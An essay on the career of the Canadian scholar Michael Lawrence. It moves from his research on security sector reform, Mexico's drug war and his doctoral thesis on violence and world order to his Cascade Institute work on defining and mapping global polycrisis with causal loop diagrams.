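# Michael Lawrence: from research on security and violent conflict to the study of global polycrisis

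## Education and research on security and violent conflict, to 2020

Michael Lawrence is a Canadian scholar of global governance, the study of how states, international bodies and other actors handle problems that no single government controls. He is a fellow in the polycrisis program of the Cascade Institute, a research centre at Royal Roads University in British Columbia. Researchers know him best as lead author of *Global polycrisis* (2024), in which he, Thomas Homer-Dixon and four colleagues explain how crises in separate global systems, such as food, energy or finance, become causally entangled. In *Peering into polycrisis* (2024), Royal Roads University lists his areas of expertise as global governance, societal collapse, and conflict and security. He worked on conflict and security first.

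Lawrence earned a master's degree in global governance in 2011 and a doctorate in 2020, according to the Balsillie School of International Affairs profile *Michael Lawrence*. He also worked for the Colombian Campaign Against Landmines; for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario; and for the Security Governance Group, an international affairs consultancy. The consultancy's president and co-founder, Mark Sedra, specializes in Afghanistan, according to the school's profile *Mark Sedra*. Only the CIGI job can be dated, and only approximately. Lawrence's author's note to a paper on Mexico's drug war describes him as a research officer in CIGI's Global Security Program, on an internship grant from Canada's Department of National Defence. The paper cites press reports from January 2012, so it was finished no earlier than that month.

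### Security sector reform without a strong state

Security sector reform is outside support for rebuilding a country's police, army, courts and the bodies that oversee them, usually after a war. *Security Sector Reform as a Wicked Problem*, a chapter from Cambridge University Press, describes it as a standard tool of intervention in conflict-affected states, intended to produce a democratic and accountable security sector. In practice, reformers have tried both to give the state a monopoly on the legitimate use of force and to restrain the state by law. In *Engaging Non-State Security Providers*, the political scientist Timothy Donais (2017) conveys the scale of this task with Louise Andersen's remark that reformers have to build Hobbes's Leviathan, the all-powerful state, as well as tame it.

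Where the state is weak, most of the people who provide security do not work for it. GSDRC, in *Donor policy approaches to security and justice* (2014), repeats an OECD estimate that non-state providers deliver at least 80 per cent of justice services in sub-Saharan Africa. Donais gives a similar figure for security and justice combined, across all the countries that receive this kind of aid, but warns that it is hard to verify. Writers seem to have broadened the estimate's scope as they repeated it. Even if the true share is much lower, the usual approach has a problem, because reformers would have to move a great deal of power to a government that has never exercised it, and the people who hold that power tend to resist. Ken Menkhaus found that non-state providers in Somalia were more capable than the state's forces across most of the country and had strong economic reasons to keep things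 as they were. The other half of the program, making rulers answerable to courts, fares little better, since rulers in an insecure country gain little by submitting to them.

In a 2012 paper for CIGI, *Towards a Non-State Security Sector Reform Strategy*, Lawrence argued that reformers need a strategy for non-state security providers, meaning the militias, customary authorities, neighbourhood groups and private companies that protect people in place of the state. Such a strategy depends on knowing these groups well enough to decide which are fit to work with. Lawrence cites one test, by Ulrich Schneckener, that classifies groups by whether they act from greed or grievance, whether they hold territory, and whether they want change or the status quo. The presumption is that groups with a political agenda, territory and an interest in change will be the easiest to reform.

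He then sets out three broader ways of analysing a provider. One is functionalist and looks at the purpose the provider serves. When a community faces new threats, people improvise ways to cope, and some of these become lasting institutions. Scholars have often explained European integration after 1945 in the same way, as cooperation that deepened because governments faced shared problems. An analyst using this approach asks which threats the community and its protectors face.

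In another approach, analysts examine where a security provider gets its resources and what bargaining and accountability come with them. Lawrence draws here on William Reno's work on West African militias. Some militias lived off the patronage networks of ruling regimes, so they did not need the local population and preyed on it. Others received no regime money and depended on their communities for resources and support, which gave them a reason to serve those communities. They worked through local customs and institutions more than through coercion, and residents received a degree of protection in return for their support.

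The remaining approach concerns shared values. A common civic, tribal, religious or union identity can determine who has the right to provide security, by what rules, and whether the public will accept it. Lawrence cites Tobias Debiel and colleagues, who traced durable non-state governance in Afghanistan and Somaliland to "shared mental models" based on common ethnic identity. They argue that elders and warlords embedded in a society are less free to act than outsiders suppose, because their followers' expectations constrain them.

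Of these, the question about means looks the most useful to a reformer making a decision. Money and supplies leave traces, and Reno's cases include a mechanism linking a militia's source of funds to how it treats people. The question also helps identify groups that might pass Schneckener's test, such as a militia that holds territory and sincerely wants political change but lives off smuggling and owes the residents nothing.

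### The rule-of-law objection

Donais discusses why many practitioners object to working with such groups at all. He uses Thomas Carothers's definition of the rule of law, which requires laws that are public, clear and equally binding on everyone. Militias and chiefs draw their authority from outside the law, so a resident with a complaint against one may have no court to take it to. Donais also thinks the line between protective and predatory militias is less stable than it appears in Reno's cases. The same militia can protect one part of a community and prey on another, and opinions of it change over time. Community ties have restrained some warlords and militias, but they don't guarantee lasting restraint. Rivalry among armed providers is another danger, and Donais suggests that South Sudan's descent into civil war after independence is an example.

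Lawrence proposes keeping the state but changing its role. In the passage Donais quotes, the state sets broad parameters for security provision, "particularly standards of human rights, accessibility and accountability", while others provide much of the security. Bruce Baker and Eric Scheye had proposed a similar role for the state in 2007, with it monitoring, licensing and regulating. In the CIGI paper, Lawrence adds that the state might empower local civil society groups to monitor, audit and negotiate with private security companies. He expected this to be easier with national firms than with international ones.

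This meets the objection in principle, because a provider can answer to rules without belonging to the state. In practice, a government that cannot police its own territory will struggle to inspect the people who do. Donais, who himself defends a loose version of the rule of law, responds with a longer timetable in which the state first defers to non-state providers, then shares authority with them, and asserts its primacy only in the long run. Governments may not accept even that. Donais cites Lawrence's paper for the point that states regard security as the core of statehood and are unlikely to welcome sharing it.

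Donais calls the paper an "otherwise excellent discussion" but asks who would carry out the strategy. Lawrence refers to local civil society, which Donais considers poorly suited to the task. Lawrence also wants new channels of communication among providers, citizens, civil society, international actors and the state. Donais thinks this risks becoming a version of contact theory, the hope that people who meet will come to get along. The criticism seems right about the plan, but it does not address the diagnosis. Donais proposes loose networks of practitioners who share goals and learn as they go, but does not say who would organise them either.

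The diagnosis has held up in later work. Megan Price and Michael Warren (2017), in *Reimagining SSR in Contexts of Security Pluralism*, found that reform policy still failed to account for the mix of state and non-state providers in most of the places where outsiders intervene. The African Security Sector Network, in *Informal Security Providers* (2025), was still examining how informal networks affect decisions in the security sector, and how interventions by bodies such as the United Nations and the World Bank can shape the resulting hybrid systems.

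### Mexico's drug war as a complex system

Donais complained that outsiders fail to treat the security sectors of war-torn countries as complex systems. Lawrence had been thinking in those terms since his master's degree. A complex system is a set of interacting parts whose joint behaviour nobody could work out by studying each part separately. Emergence occurs when a whole has properties that its parts do not have on their own. For example, a traffic jam can move backwards along a road while every car in it moves forwards. Feedback occurs when a change has effects that strengthen or weaken that change.

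Lawrence first applied these ideas at length in *A Complex Systems Approach to the Drug War in Mexico*, which he adapted from his master's research paper. Homer-Dixon and Kathryn Hochstetler supervised the original paper, and Lawrence did the research before September 2011. He describes the approach as a loose set of concepts rather than a coherent theory. He was drawn to its account of how order can form without anyone planning it.

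The case was puzzling because violence rose even as the government's offensive against the drug trafficking organisations was, by some measures, working. President Felipe Calderón had launched the offensive in December 2006, with 50,000 troops and an estimated 30,000 federal officers. In 2010 alone the government captured or killed 10 of its 24 most wanted drug figures. Yet annual deaths from drug violence rose from 2,275 in 2007 to more than 11,000 in 2010, and the total passed 47,000 in under five years.

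Lawrence treated the fighting between the Mexican state and the drug trade as a contest between two systems for extracting resources, each trying to build a social order that would keep the resources coming. Most other accounts focused on the chaos or on particular kingpins. Mexico was partway through a transition from decades of patronage and authoritarian rule to free-market democracy and the rule of law, and the traffickers were building a criminal order in the gaps this transition left. Lawrence drew on thermodynamics and on Joseph Tainter's work on how resources support social organisation to compare what each side could build from its resources. The two resource bases favour different styles of organisation, with different capacities to adapt and recover, and Lawrence concluded that these differences give the drug trade the advantage. Arresting leaders therefore does little lasting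 good, because the conditions that produced them remain.

The paper also contains a good example of feedback. As traffickers grew more violent, the government deployed more specialised soldiers against them. Some of these soldiers defected and became a key source of recruits for the gangs, which could then fight harder.

Lawrence calls the account preliminary and says that information was scarce. A larger limitation, which he acknowledges in a footnote, is that he concentrates on the conflict between the state and the traffickers, although a second conflict, among the traffickers themselves, probably caused most of the deaths. His comparison of the state and the drug trade therefore explains only part of the killing. In a note on the website of the Waterloo Institute for Complexity & Innovation, which published the paper, he later recommended reading it alongside a study from the Applied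 Systems Thinking Institute that mapped the causal loops of the same war.

### The doctoral thesis

Homer-Dixon also supervised Lawrence's doctorate. The Cascade Institute's *Team* page describes Homer-Dixon as its founder and executive director, with a doctorate from MIT, who studies threats to global security such as economic instability, climate change and energy scarcity. *Reflections by Thomas Homer-Dixon* (2026), from the Canada School of Public Service, sums up his life's work as the study of links between environmental stress, conflict and complex systems. Lawrence defended his thesis on 19 December 2019. The Balsillie School's notice *PhD Dissertation Defence* lists Daniel Gorman and David Welch as committee members, Alexander Lanoszka of Waterloo's political science department as internal/external examiner, and Jack Donnelly of the University of Denver as external examiner. The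 University of Waterloo published the thesis in January 2020 as *Violence, Conflict, and World Order*.

It claims that violent conflict and world order coevolve, meaning each changes the other over time. World order here means the lasting pattern of actors, relations, institutions, technologies and worldviews that organises world politics.

In the opening chapter, Lawrence criticises the two fields that do most of the research on war. He argues that International Relations takes states as given without explaining where they come from, has trouble accounting for change in the system as a whole, and remains fixated on anarchy, the absence of any government above states. In his view, Comparative Politics, which studies countries from the inside, puts too much weight on domestic causes of violence and retains some assumptions of modernisation theory, the old view that all societies follow the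 same path from traditional to modern. He also objects to the word "war" because it narrows what researchers look at. After identifying several long-run trends in warfare, he proposes treating violence, conflict and order as separate concepts. This distinction is useful for a case like Mexico, where a great deal of violence accompanied the building of an order.

Chapter two says what a world order consists of, and emergence does most of the work. Lawrence finds it in three places:

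- Individuals form collective agents, such as states or armed movements, with an internal organisation of their own. He draws here on complex adaptive systems and on structuration theory, which holds that people reproduce social structures by acting within them.
- The agents form relations through which they constitute, reproduce and transform one another. A state, for instance, is partly a product of its dealings with other states. The sources for this step are political economy and constructivism, the school that stresses shared ideas and identities.
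- Worldviews, institutions and technologies combine into what he calls "emergent schematic assemblages". The term is heavy, but the thought is simple enough: these things spread through a whole society, no single actor owns them, and they deserve treatment as social entities in themselves.

From this he takes the features of world order that matter most for the rest of the argument: the assemblages, how far actors differ from one another, and their interaction capacity (roughly, how much contact and exchange the system allows).

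In the third chapter, Lawrence applies the scheme to violence. He argues that the structure of world order contains three broad sets of conflicts. Each evolves, breaks out in violence of a particular character, and sorts social actors into different kinds. Interaction capacity and the prevailing worldviews, institutions and technologies shape how this happens. The violence then reshapes the order that produced it. On this view, the state is partly an outcome of past conflict, so International Relations is wrong to treat it as a fixed starting point.

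Coevolution is hard to show. If organised crime spreads as trade and travel expand, that fits the thesis, but it fits equally well with a one-way effect of globalisation on violence. The thesis also needs separate evidence that violence changes order.

In chapter four, Lawrence examines the rise of organised crime and of reactionary fundamentalist identity movements, and links both to globalisation. He argues that they challenge statehood as the basic organising logic of world politics, and that their violence rivals war in lethality even though it fits ordinary notions of war poorly. The Mexican death toll makes the claim about violence easy to accept. The claim about statehood is more speculative, and Lawrence says that the cases suggest possible future paths for world order.

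### Ideas that reappear later

Lawrence has documented some of this continuity. In *Complexity and Global Governance* (2023), the outline for a graduate seminar at Waterloo, he lists both the thesis and the Mexico paper as further reading. He gives a week to worldviews, institutions and technologies, and repeats the complaint that International Relations takes states for granted. He also includes Tainter under both energy and societal collapse. Students had to draw a causal loop diagram of 10 to 15 factors, with arrows showing which factors raise or lower others. He had admired this method in the other study of Mexico's drug war.

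It is a fairly safe inference that Lawrence carried ideas from the thesis into his polycrisis research. Lawrence and colleagues list complex systems and feedbacks among the keywords of the 2024 paper, and its question about how crises in different systems affect one another has the same form as the thesis's question about violence and order. Emergence probably carries over too, in the idea that entangled crises cause harm that none of them would cause alone. Violent conflict was the whole subject of the thesis, but the Balsillie School's description of his current research lists security last among eight global systems, after governance, energy, food, the economy, climate, ecology and technology.

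## Joining the Cascade Institute and defining global polycrisis, 2020 to January 2024

Less than two weeks after Lawrence defended his thesis, Homer-Dixon left the University of Waterloo to direct the new Cascade Institute. He started on 1 January 2020, by his own account on the Royal Roads University website. The institute is named after Cascadia, its home region on the Pacific coast, and after cascades, changes that spread through one system after another. According to the institute's *Media Kit*, its researchers try to anticipate harmful cascades and to start beneficial ones with small, well-placed interventions. When the institute launched publicly in late April, the COVID-19 pandemic was already an example of a cascade. In The Canadian Press' *B.C. university creates institute to take microscope-telescope view of pandemic* (2020), Homer-Dixon argued that it could topple social and economic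 structures like dominoes, or push them onto new paths.

Lawrence joined the Cascade Institute as a postdoctoral researcher and was publishing by June 2020. *From COVID-19 to a more resilient future* (2020) argued that Canada needed three linked transitions after the pandemic: more local governance, an economy with a basic income and a reformed tax system, and a move from fossil fuels to renewable energy. His August brief, *Shocking global inequality* (2020), is closer to his later work. It examined how the pandemic was interacting with entrenched inequality between the richest and poorest people, and warned that national responses could widen the gap. He and his co-authors later used this interaction as an example of a crisis deepening a slow-moving problem. His University of Waterloo profile also credits him with work on the risk of an economic depression.

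While at the institute, Lawrence led Complexity Education for Action, a project to bring complex systems thinking into several levels of education, partly through narrated slideshows. He also taught his graduate seminar at Waterloo in fall 2021 and winter 2023. The 2023 outline includes much of the theory behind the polycrisis paper. Students spent a week on resilience and critical transitions, in which a system shifts abruptly from one stable condition to another. They spent another on systemic risk, the risk that a failure in one part of a system spreads and disrupts the whole. For the week on societal collapse, Lawrence assigned a 2021 conference paper he had written with Homer-Dixon.

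### Mapping the war in Ukraine

Four weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Cascade Institute convened eight experts to look for effects of the war that others had missed. Their fields, listed in the institute's *The global systemic consequences of the Ukraine-Russia War*, included food systems, finance, international security and climate policy. The institute reconvened the panel on 5 May.

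In *Mapping the global systemic consequences of the Ukraine-Russia war*, Lawrence turned the panel's findings into a causal loop diagram. Each box is a crisis in one of six systems, and a plus or minus sign on each arrow shows whether two factors move together or in opposite directions. The diagram has four loops, including one that runs through war, energy and food, another that runs through the economic downturn, and a slower one that links economic hardship to nationalist ideology and weaker international cooperation.

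The slowest loop, which takes decades, connects climate change and conflict. Weaker climate action worsens the climate crisis, and the resulting droughts and floods displace people and make resources scarcer. Displacement and scarcity contribute to violence, which leads governments to spend more on security, and this spending further weakens climate action. Two links are inverse (more climate action means less climate damage, and more security spending means less climate action). They cancel out, so a change anywhere in the loop reinforces itself.

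The map is a good record of what informed people were worried about in spring 2022. It is weaker as a forecast because the arrows don't show the size of each effect, so a reader can't tell which loops are strong enough to matter.

### Lowering the threshold

Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern introduced the word "polycrisis" in *Homeland Earth* (1999) to describe the planet's intersecting crises, and the sociologist Mark Swilling adopted it in 2013 for crises in the global political economy. European leaders then applied it to the European Union's troubles of the 2010s. The historian Adam Tooze championed the term in 2022, and it reached a wide audience at the World Economic Forum's Davos meeting in January 2023.

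The institute's definition of global polycrisis changed considerably during 2022. In April, Homer-Dixon and Scott Janzwood, the institute's research director, who also has a Waterloo doctorate in global governance, set a very high threshold in *What Is a Global Polycrisis?* (Janzwood and Homer-Dixon 2022). They required at least three interacting systemic risks with the potential to cause a "cascading, runaway failure" of natural and social systems, one that would damage humanity's prospects "irreversibly and catastrophically". They borrowed this threshold from research on global catastrophic risk, where some scholars set it at harm to a tenth of the world's population.

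In July 2022, *A call for an international research program* (Homer-Dixon, Renn and colleagues) still described a single "macro-crisis" with irreversible effects. Lawrence was not one of its five authors, but all of them later wrote the 2024 paper with him.

He became first author of the discussion paper in its second version, *What is a global polycrisis?*, also from 2022 and written with Janzwood and Homer-Dixon. This version replaced risks with actual crises in the definition and required only that these "significantly degrade humanity's prospects". The change coincided with his arrival, so it may well have been his idea. In April 2022 a global polycrisis had meant a catastrophe that might happen. The new wording allowed the institute to claim that one was already under way, and by December Lawrence was writing about "our present polycrisis".

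That phrase comes from *'Polycrisis' may be a buzzword* (Lawrence, 2022), an article credited solely to Michael Murray Lawrence, who is the same person as Michael Lawrence. The Conversation's page *Michael Murray Lawrence* lists his 2020 Waterloo doctorate and his polycrisis post at Cascade, and the institute published a longer version of the article under the name Michael Lawrence.

In that longer version, *Polycrisis*, Lawrence agreed with Tooze that interacting shocks do more harm than the same shocks separately. He rejected Tooze's suggestion that earlier crises had single causes and single fixes, citing the collapse of empires and the oil shocks of the 1970s. He thought the new element was the scale of ecological damage, which now threatens every other global system. He also disagreed with Mathew Davies and Christopher Hobson, two International Relations scholars who wanted readers to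 accept the discomfort of not understanding. Lawrence found this "just a bit unsatisfying" and thought a useful concept should reduce some of the uncertainty.

He then addressed the complaint that powerful interests, rather than ignorance, prevent action. Lawrence accepted that greed and power make things worse, but replied that experts know far more about individual risks than about how they interact. Epidemiologists had predicted a pandemic, but he suggested that nobody had predicted that public health measures would combine with polarisation and misinformation to produce the "freedom convoy" protest in Ottawa. The example supports his claim about ignorance. It gives less support to the hope that polycrisis research would have done better, since such a protest depends on many local accidents.

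### How one system enters crisis

Lawrence and his co-authors released a preprint in June 2023, and *Global Sustainability* published the final paper as a review article on 17 January 2024. Two of the co-authors, Homer-Dixon and Janzwood, were his colleagues at Cascade. The others were Johan Rockström, who directs the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany; Jonathan Donges, who works there and at the Stockholm Resilience Centre; and Ortwin Renn, who studies risk at the Research Institute for Sustainability, also in Potsdam. Lawrence and Homer-Dixon developed the framework and wrote the text, Janzwood edited it, and the others commented on it.

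By Lawrence and colleagues' definition, a global polycrisis occurs when crises in several global systems become causally entangled and, as a result, "significantly degrade humanity's prospects". A global system is a worldwide network that serves a function, such as food, energy, finance or health. They divide the world into eight of these systems and call this one plausible scheme among others, since the boundaries are hard to draw.

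Lawrence and his co-authors define a crisis as a sudden event or series of events that seriously harms many people in a fairly short time. By this standard, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was not a crisis, because it created an acute risk of nuclear war but the harm never came. They want a definition that researchers can check against facts, partly because politicians can declare a crisis to justify emergency measures.

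Their model of a crisis has two ingredients:

- A stress is a slow-moving pressure, building over years or decades, that makes a system less able to withstand shocks. Rising inequality and climate heating are examples.
- A trigger is a fast event, lasting days or months, that tips a stressed system into crisis. It is usually local and hard to predict, like a bankruptcy or an uprising.

The paper compares the system to a ball in a basin. Stabilising feedbacks keep the ball near the bottom despite constant small disturbances. Stresses weaken those feedbacks, which makes the basin shallower, until a trigger that would once have had little effect can knock the ball out. The system is then in crisis until the ball settles. The ball may roll back into the old basin, where another crisis is likely if the basin is still shallow, or it may settle in a new one, which completes a critical transition.

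The new basin can be terrible. Slavery and imperialism caused immense suffering for centuries because, as the authors point out, both were stable. Such harms therefore fall outside the definition of crisis.

The financial crisis of 2008–9 is their example of a crisis in a single system. The stresses were growing global trade in opaque securities based on overvalued housing, and closer links between the balance sheets of large financial firms, which owned one another's products. The trigger was the collapse of Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, which started a cascade of defaults. Central banks ended the crisis by rescuing major banks, sharply cutting interest rates and injecting huge amounts of money. The economy then settled into a new basin of weak demand, low growth and very low interest rates, which lasted until COVID-19.

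The model fits this history well and explains why one bankruptcy could do so much damage, but it was applied after the outcome was known. If the main evidence that a basin had become shallow is that the ball left it, the model will fit any crisis. Testing it would require measuring the stress beforehand and predicting how large a shock the system could absorb.

### How crises spread between systems

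Lawrence and his colleagues took their three main routes between crises from ecology. Juan Rocha and colleagues had compared thirty kinds of critical transition in ecosystems and found three ways one transition can affect another. Lawrence's group renamed two of them and applied all three to global systems.

*Common stresses* are pressures that each weaken several systems at once. An ageing population, for example, increases demand for health care while shrinking the workforce that pays for it. *Domino effects* occur when a crisis in one system creates a stress or trigger in another, or changes the course of a crisis already under way there. *Inter-systemic feedbacks* are loops that run through two or more systems, and they worsen crises more often than they dampen them.

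The paper adds finer categories, including the common trigger, a single event that sets off crises in several systems. In 2022, Lawrence had used the war in Ukraine to illustrate "common drivers", a looser category that did not separate stresses from triggers. In the 2024 paper, the war is a common trigger.

Several of the paper's examples concern COVID-19 and its aftermath, and together they form a chain:

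1. Climate heating, a stress in the Earth system, disrupts habitats and brings people into contact with unfamiliar animal species.
2. More contact makes it more likely that a virus will pass from animals to people. That event is the trigger for a pandemic.
3. The pandemic triggers a second crisis, in health care, which then makes the pandemic worse. This link is a feedback between two systems.
4. The pandemic also reaches the economy. It deepens inequality, which is a stress, while heavy government spending in response triggers inflation.
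5. Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the sanctions that followed set off crises in the food and energy systems. Prices there rise in an economy that already has inflation.

Some of these links are more secure than others. The first concerns probability and is not a claim that climate heating caused COVID-19. The feedback between the pandemic and health care is much easier to accept, because a hospital without free beds cannot treat new patients properly. On inflation, Lawrence wrote in 2022 that stimulus spending and supply shortages had contributed "among other factors", which leaves open how much each contributed.

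The feedback example is more speculative and extends further into the future. Economic turmoil creates grievances that help populist leaders take power. They promote nationalism, weaken the rule of law and pull their countries away from the world economy. This usually deepens the turmoil, but the leaders can blame foreigners or internal enemies for it and tighten their hold on power. The authors see this loop over the last decade in countries as different as Venezuela, Turkey and Sri Lanka.

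They then extend it. Less cooperation between countries weakens climate action, extreme weather drives migration, and migration feeds the same nationalism. The spiral ends in civil violence and war, the subjects of Lawrence's thesis. Much of this was already in his 2022 map. They conclude that people's ideological reactions will strongly shape what happens, since many of the loops pass through nationalism. That may be true, but the diagram is weak evidence for it, because they chose how many arrows to connect to nationalism.

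### Polycrisis, systemic risk and coincidence

A standard example of systemic risk is a drought that ruins harvests, causes food shortages in another region and ends in riots. Lawrence and colleagues distinguish this kind of risk, a harm that might occur, from a polycrisis, which consists of causal chains already doing harm. A polycrisis also arises from several systems, while scholars usually trace a systemic risk to one or two. Lawrence and colleagues see complexity as a property of the systems themselves and the risks as a product of that complexity.

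The number of systems is probably the least important of these differences. In a footnote, the authors accept that two systems in crisis would technically be enough, but they think the concept only becomes useful with three or more, when the possible combinations multiply. Liu and Renn's *Polycrisis and Systemic Risk* has since narrowed the gap, noting that research on systemic risk also covers multiple, interacting risks and proposing a concept to connect the two fields. This does less to weaken the distinction between possible and actual harm.

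Lawrence and colleagues count crises as a polycrisis only if they affect one another enough to cause harm that differs from, and usually exceeds, what they would have caused separately. An earthquake and an unrelated banking failure in the same week would not qualify. They criticise a dictionary definition that requires only simultaneous catastrophes. Their own requirement is clear but hard to check, since nobody can observe the pandemic of 2020 in a world with less connected economies.

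The paper deliberately leaves the amount of harm vague so that later researchers can refine it. The Cascade Institute's *Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis Guide* (April 2024) kept the phrase about humanity's prospects, but the institute's later program page, *Polycrisis*, says that the entangled crises "cause major human harm". The page attributes this wording to the 2024 paper, which puts it differently. The new phrase is easier to apply because researchers can count deaths and lost income, while judging humanity's prospects requires a view of the future.

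### The evidence for a present polycrisis

Lawrence and colleagues argue that the world is in a worsening polycrisis. They list inflation with low growth, volatile food and energy markets, conflict between major powers, political unrest, extreme weather and the after-effects of COVID-19. They count the 1970s oil shocks and the 2008–9 crisis as earlier cases, but accept that some readers may not consider these truly global.

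They give two reasons for thinking the present polycrisis is unprecedented. The first is that the world is far more connected and its parts have become more alike, which lets failures spread quickly. Air freight grew sixfold between 1980 and 2020, and the value of world merchandise trade, not adjusted for inflation, grew twelvefold between 1980 and 2022. The second reason, which Lawrence had given in 2022, is that human activity has pushed the planet's physical and ecological systems far from their earlier equilibrium.

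The paper supports its claim of entanglement with a conceptual framework and illustrative cases, but no statistical test. This matters most for the claim that global crises are synchronising. The authors compare crises to metronomes on a sliding platform, which fall into step because each one moves the platform under the others. Trade, finance and communications networks would be the platform. But wars lack the regular beat of metronomes, and the authors also use "synchronisation" loosely for events in quick succession. Establishing even the loose version would require counting crises over a long period and showing that they cluster more than chance would predict.

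Lawrence and his co-authors write that the present crises are "certainly interconnected, although exactly how remains unclear", and they call for better measures of the causal links. They also criticise the World Economic Forum's risk maps for showing correlations, drawn from surveys of business leaders, instead of causes. Their own diagrams propose causes but do not establish how strong each link is.

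The paper recommends that governments deal with interactions among crises, change the structure of systems as well as respond to events, and look for places where a small action could have a large effect. Cambridge University Press gave an example of these interactions in *Global collaboration of scientists needed to solve polycrisis, say researchers* (2024), its announcement of the paper. Climate change threatens harvests, but farmers who respond by using more industrial methods and clearing more land add to emissions and damage biodiversity, which further strains food production.

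The advice on structure is harder to follow. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that governments might sometimes reduce connections between systems, or build in buffers, so that failures cannot spread. But in their own example of feedback, leaders who cut their countries off from the world economy make the turmoil worse. They would limit such cuts to especially vulnerable points. They expect network maps to help find places to intervene, but the links in those maps must be measured first.

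## Guides to analysis, a research agenda and the debate over the concept, 2024 to 2025

*Global Sustainability* made the January paper the lead article of a special issue on polycrisis in the Anthropocene, a name for the present age, in which human activity has become a main force shaping the planet. Lawrence alone wrote the opening commentary, *Polycrisis in the Anthropocene* (2024), and used it to invite critical, historical and practical work as well as theory. He suggested four questions that researchers could ask about a global crisis:

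- Which system is in crisis, and where are its boundaries?
- What range of behaviour is normal for it?
- Which feedbacks used to keep it in that range, and why did they stop doing so?
- What events would show that it has left the range?

If researchers answered these questions before a crisis, events could prove them wrong, which was not possible with the January paper's after-the-fact examples.

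Lawrence admits that people will often disagree over what counts as a stress, a trigger or a crisis. He treats the flow of Syrian refugees into Europe in the mid-2010s as the trigger of a crisis in the world's migration system, but calls this debatable. The war in Ukraine is harder to classify. It is a common trigger in the January paper and a crisis in the guide Lawrence co-wrote that April. In the commentary, he calls the invasion a manifestation of a deeper crisis among major powers that no longer agree on basic rules. Some of this variation is legitimate, because a crisis in one system can be a trigger in another. But he gives no rule for choosing between the labels, so two careful analysts could map the same events differently.

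The commentary also covers three disputes. One is whether a polycrisis exists. In 2023 the World Economic Forum said the world was on the brink of one, while the historian Niall Ferguson told the Davos meeting that the idea was a mirage and the world's troubles were "just history happening". Lawrence maintains that a polycrisis is under way.

Another dispute is about whether the current polycrisis is new. The columnist Andreas Kluth saw nothing fundamentally new and wanted governments to go back to handling crises one at a time. Ville Lähde argued that the situation is so unusual that history offers almost no lessons. Lawrence thinks polycrises have happened before but never across the whole planet, and he leaves open how much researchers can learn from them. He cites Daniel Hoyer and colleagues, who compiled 150 historical cases of societies facing multiple crises and found outcomes ranging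 from collapse to progressive adaptation. That range is a reason to doubt Lähde, since researchers can study what the societies that adapted had in common. The third dispute, over power and agency, is discussed below.

### From a definition to a procedure

Lawrence's main collaborator on the next publications was Megan Shipman, another polycrisis fellow at Cascade. She has a background in neuroscience and psychology and studies global health systems. The two had presented the framework together in October 2023, in the webinar *Navigating Global Polycrisis*. In April 2024, *Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis* (Lawrence, Shipman and Homer-Dixon, 2024) rewrote the framework as a guide for governments, firms and communities.

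The guide begins with the risk assessments that organisations already use. Some are risk lists, like the World Economic Forum's annual report, which named 34 global risks in 2024. Others are flashpoint reports on places where violence may escalate, or analyses of long-term stresses. The guide's strongest criticism is of the lists, which mix triggers with stresses and treat risks as independent. Only four of the Forum's top ten risks for 2023 were in its top ten for 2024. Lawrence and his co-authors suspect availability bias, the tendency to name whatever has been in the news. The world may also have changed that year, but slow-moving stresses should not drop off a list so quickly.

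In their own approach, Lawrence and his colleagues start from stresses because triggers are too local and random to predict. During Canada's record wildfire season of 2023, several politicians blamed lightning and careless campers and ignored the conditions that made the fires so destructive, which Lawrence and his colleagues call "trigger fixation". When discussing other people's work, they acknowledge that no stress analysis has yet predicted when and where a system will tip, which limits its use for short-term decisions. The method in their guide has the same limitation.

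The guide divides stresses into three types. Pressures build up until something releases them, like a community's grievances before a revolt. Contradictions are processes that undermine themselves, such as unregulated markets that damage the society and environment they depend on. Vulnerabilities are new ways to fail that a system acquires as it grows more complex. The guide also distinguishes two kinds of trigger. Some come from another system, such as an oil price spike that stops farmers from planting. Others appear random, such as the self-immolation of a Tunisian fruit vendor that set off the Arab Spring.

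A larger change concerns how crises spread. The January paper had three main routes, one of which was feedback between systems. The guide has four pathways, sorted by which part of one system affects which part of another:

- a stress worsens a stress in another system
- a stress produces a trigger in another system
- a crisis affects another system's stresses or triggers
- a crisis alters a crisis already under way elsewhere

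Feedback now means a loop formed by these pathways. This definition is tidier because an analyst can classify each link first and look for loops afterwards.

To map a polycrisis, the analyst first picks the stresses, triggers and crises that matter most, preferably no more than 12, because larger diagrams overwhelm viewers. The analyst then arranges them and draws the causal arrows. In a domino diagram, time runs from left to right and no arrow may point backwards. In a feedback diagram, the arrows form loops. Finally, the analyst turns the diagram into a story and looks for elements with many arrows going in or out.

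When an element has many incoming arrows, each cause may be enough to produce it alone, or the causes may produce it only together. Removing a single cause prevents the effect only in the second case. A government choosing where to intervene needs to know which case applies, and Lawrence and colleagues acknowledge that finding out may take further research. The number of arrows also depends on how finely the analyst divides the causes, since splitting one cause into two boxes adds an arrow.

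### Reading a causal loop diagram

Lawrence wrote a separate manual on the drawing technique, *Causal Loop Diagrams Handbook* (2024). The Cascade Institute's *Causal Loop Diagrams Handbook Summary* (2024) describes the method as needing no specialised knowledge, though it can be counter-intuitive in places.

The plus and minus signs, which Lawrence had used in his Ukraine map, are one likely source of confusion. They show whether two things move together or in opposite directions, not whether the change is good. The April guide describes a link between food and poverty that makes a very small loop:

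food insecurity → (+) poverty → (+) food insecurity

When food is scarce or expensive, poor families spend most of their income on it and have little left for education or a business. They become poorer, which makes food harder to afford. This loop is reinforcing, because a change in either poverty or access to food leads to further change in the same direction. The loop can also run the other way if food becomes cheaper, since families then have more to invest and may become less poor.

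A balancing loop resists change. If the price of an asset rises far above its value, more owners sell (plus), and the selling brings the price down (minus). A loop with an odd number of minus signs is balancing, and one with an even number, including zero, is reinforcing.

The feedback diagrams in the January paper and the April guide contain only reinforcing loops. Lawrence said so in the commentary and called adding balancing loops, which dampen change, "the next step", but the guide left this to "more advanced diagrams". The omission matters because a diagram without balancing loops shows nothing that could stop an escalation.

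### Crises as openings for change

Lawrence and Shipman (2024), in *Positive Pathways through Polycrisis*, argue that crises are both disasters and opportunities for transformation. The ball-in-basin model suggests that feedbacks in a stable system resist reform just as they resist shocks. In a crisis those feedbacks have failed, so changes that were impossible a year earlier may become possible.

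The April guide draws a strategy from this. People who want to keep the present arrangement should strengthen the feedbacks that maintain it. Those who want to replace it should weaken those feedbacks while building up an alternative, so that the next trigger pushes the system into a better state with as little turmoil as possible.

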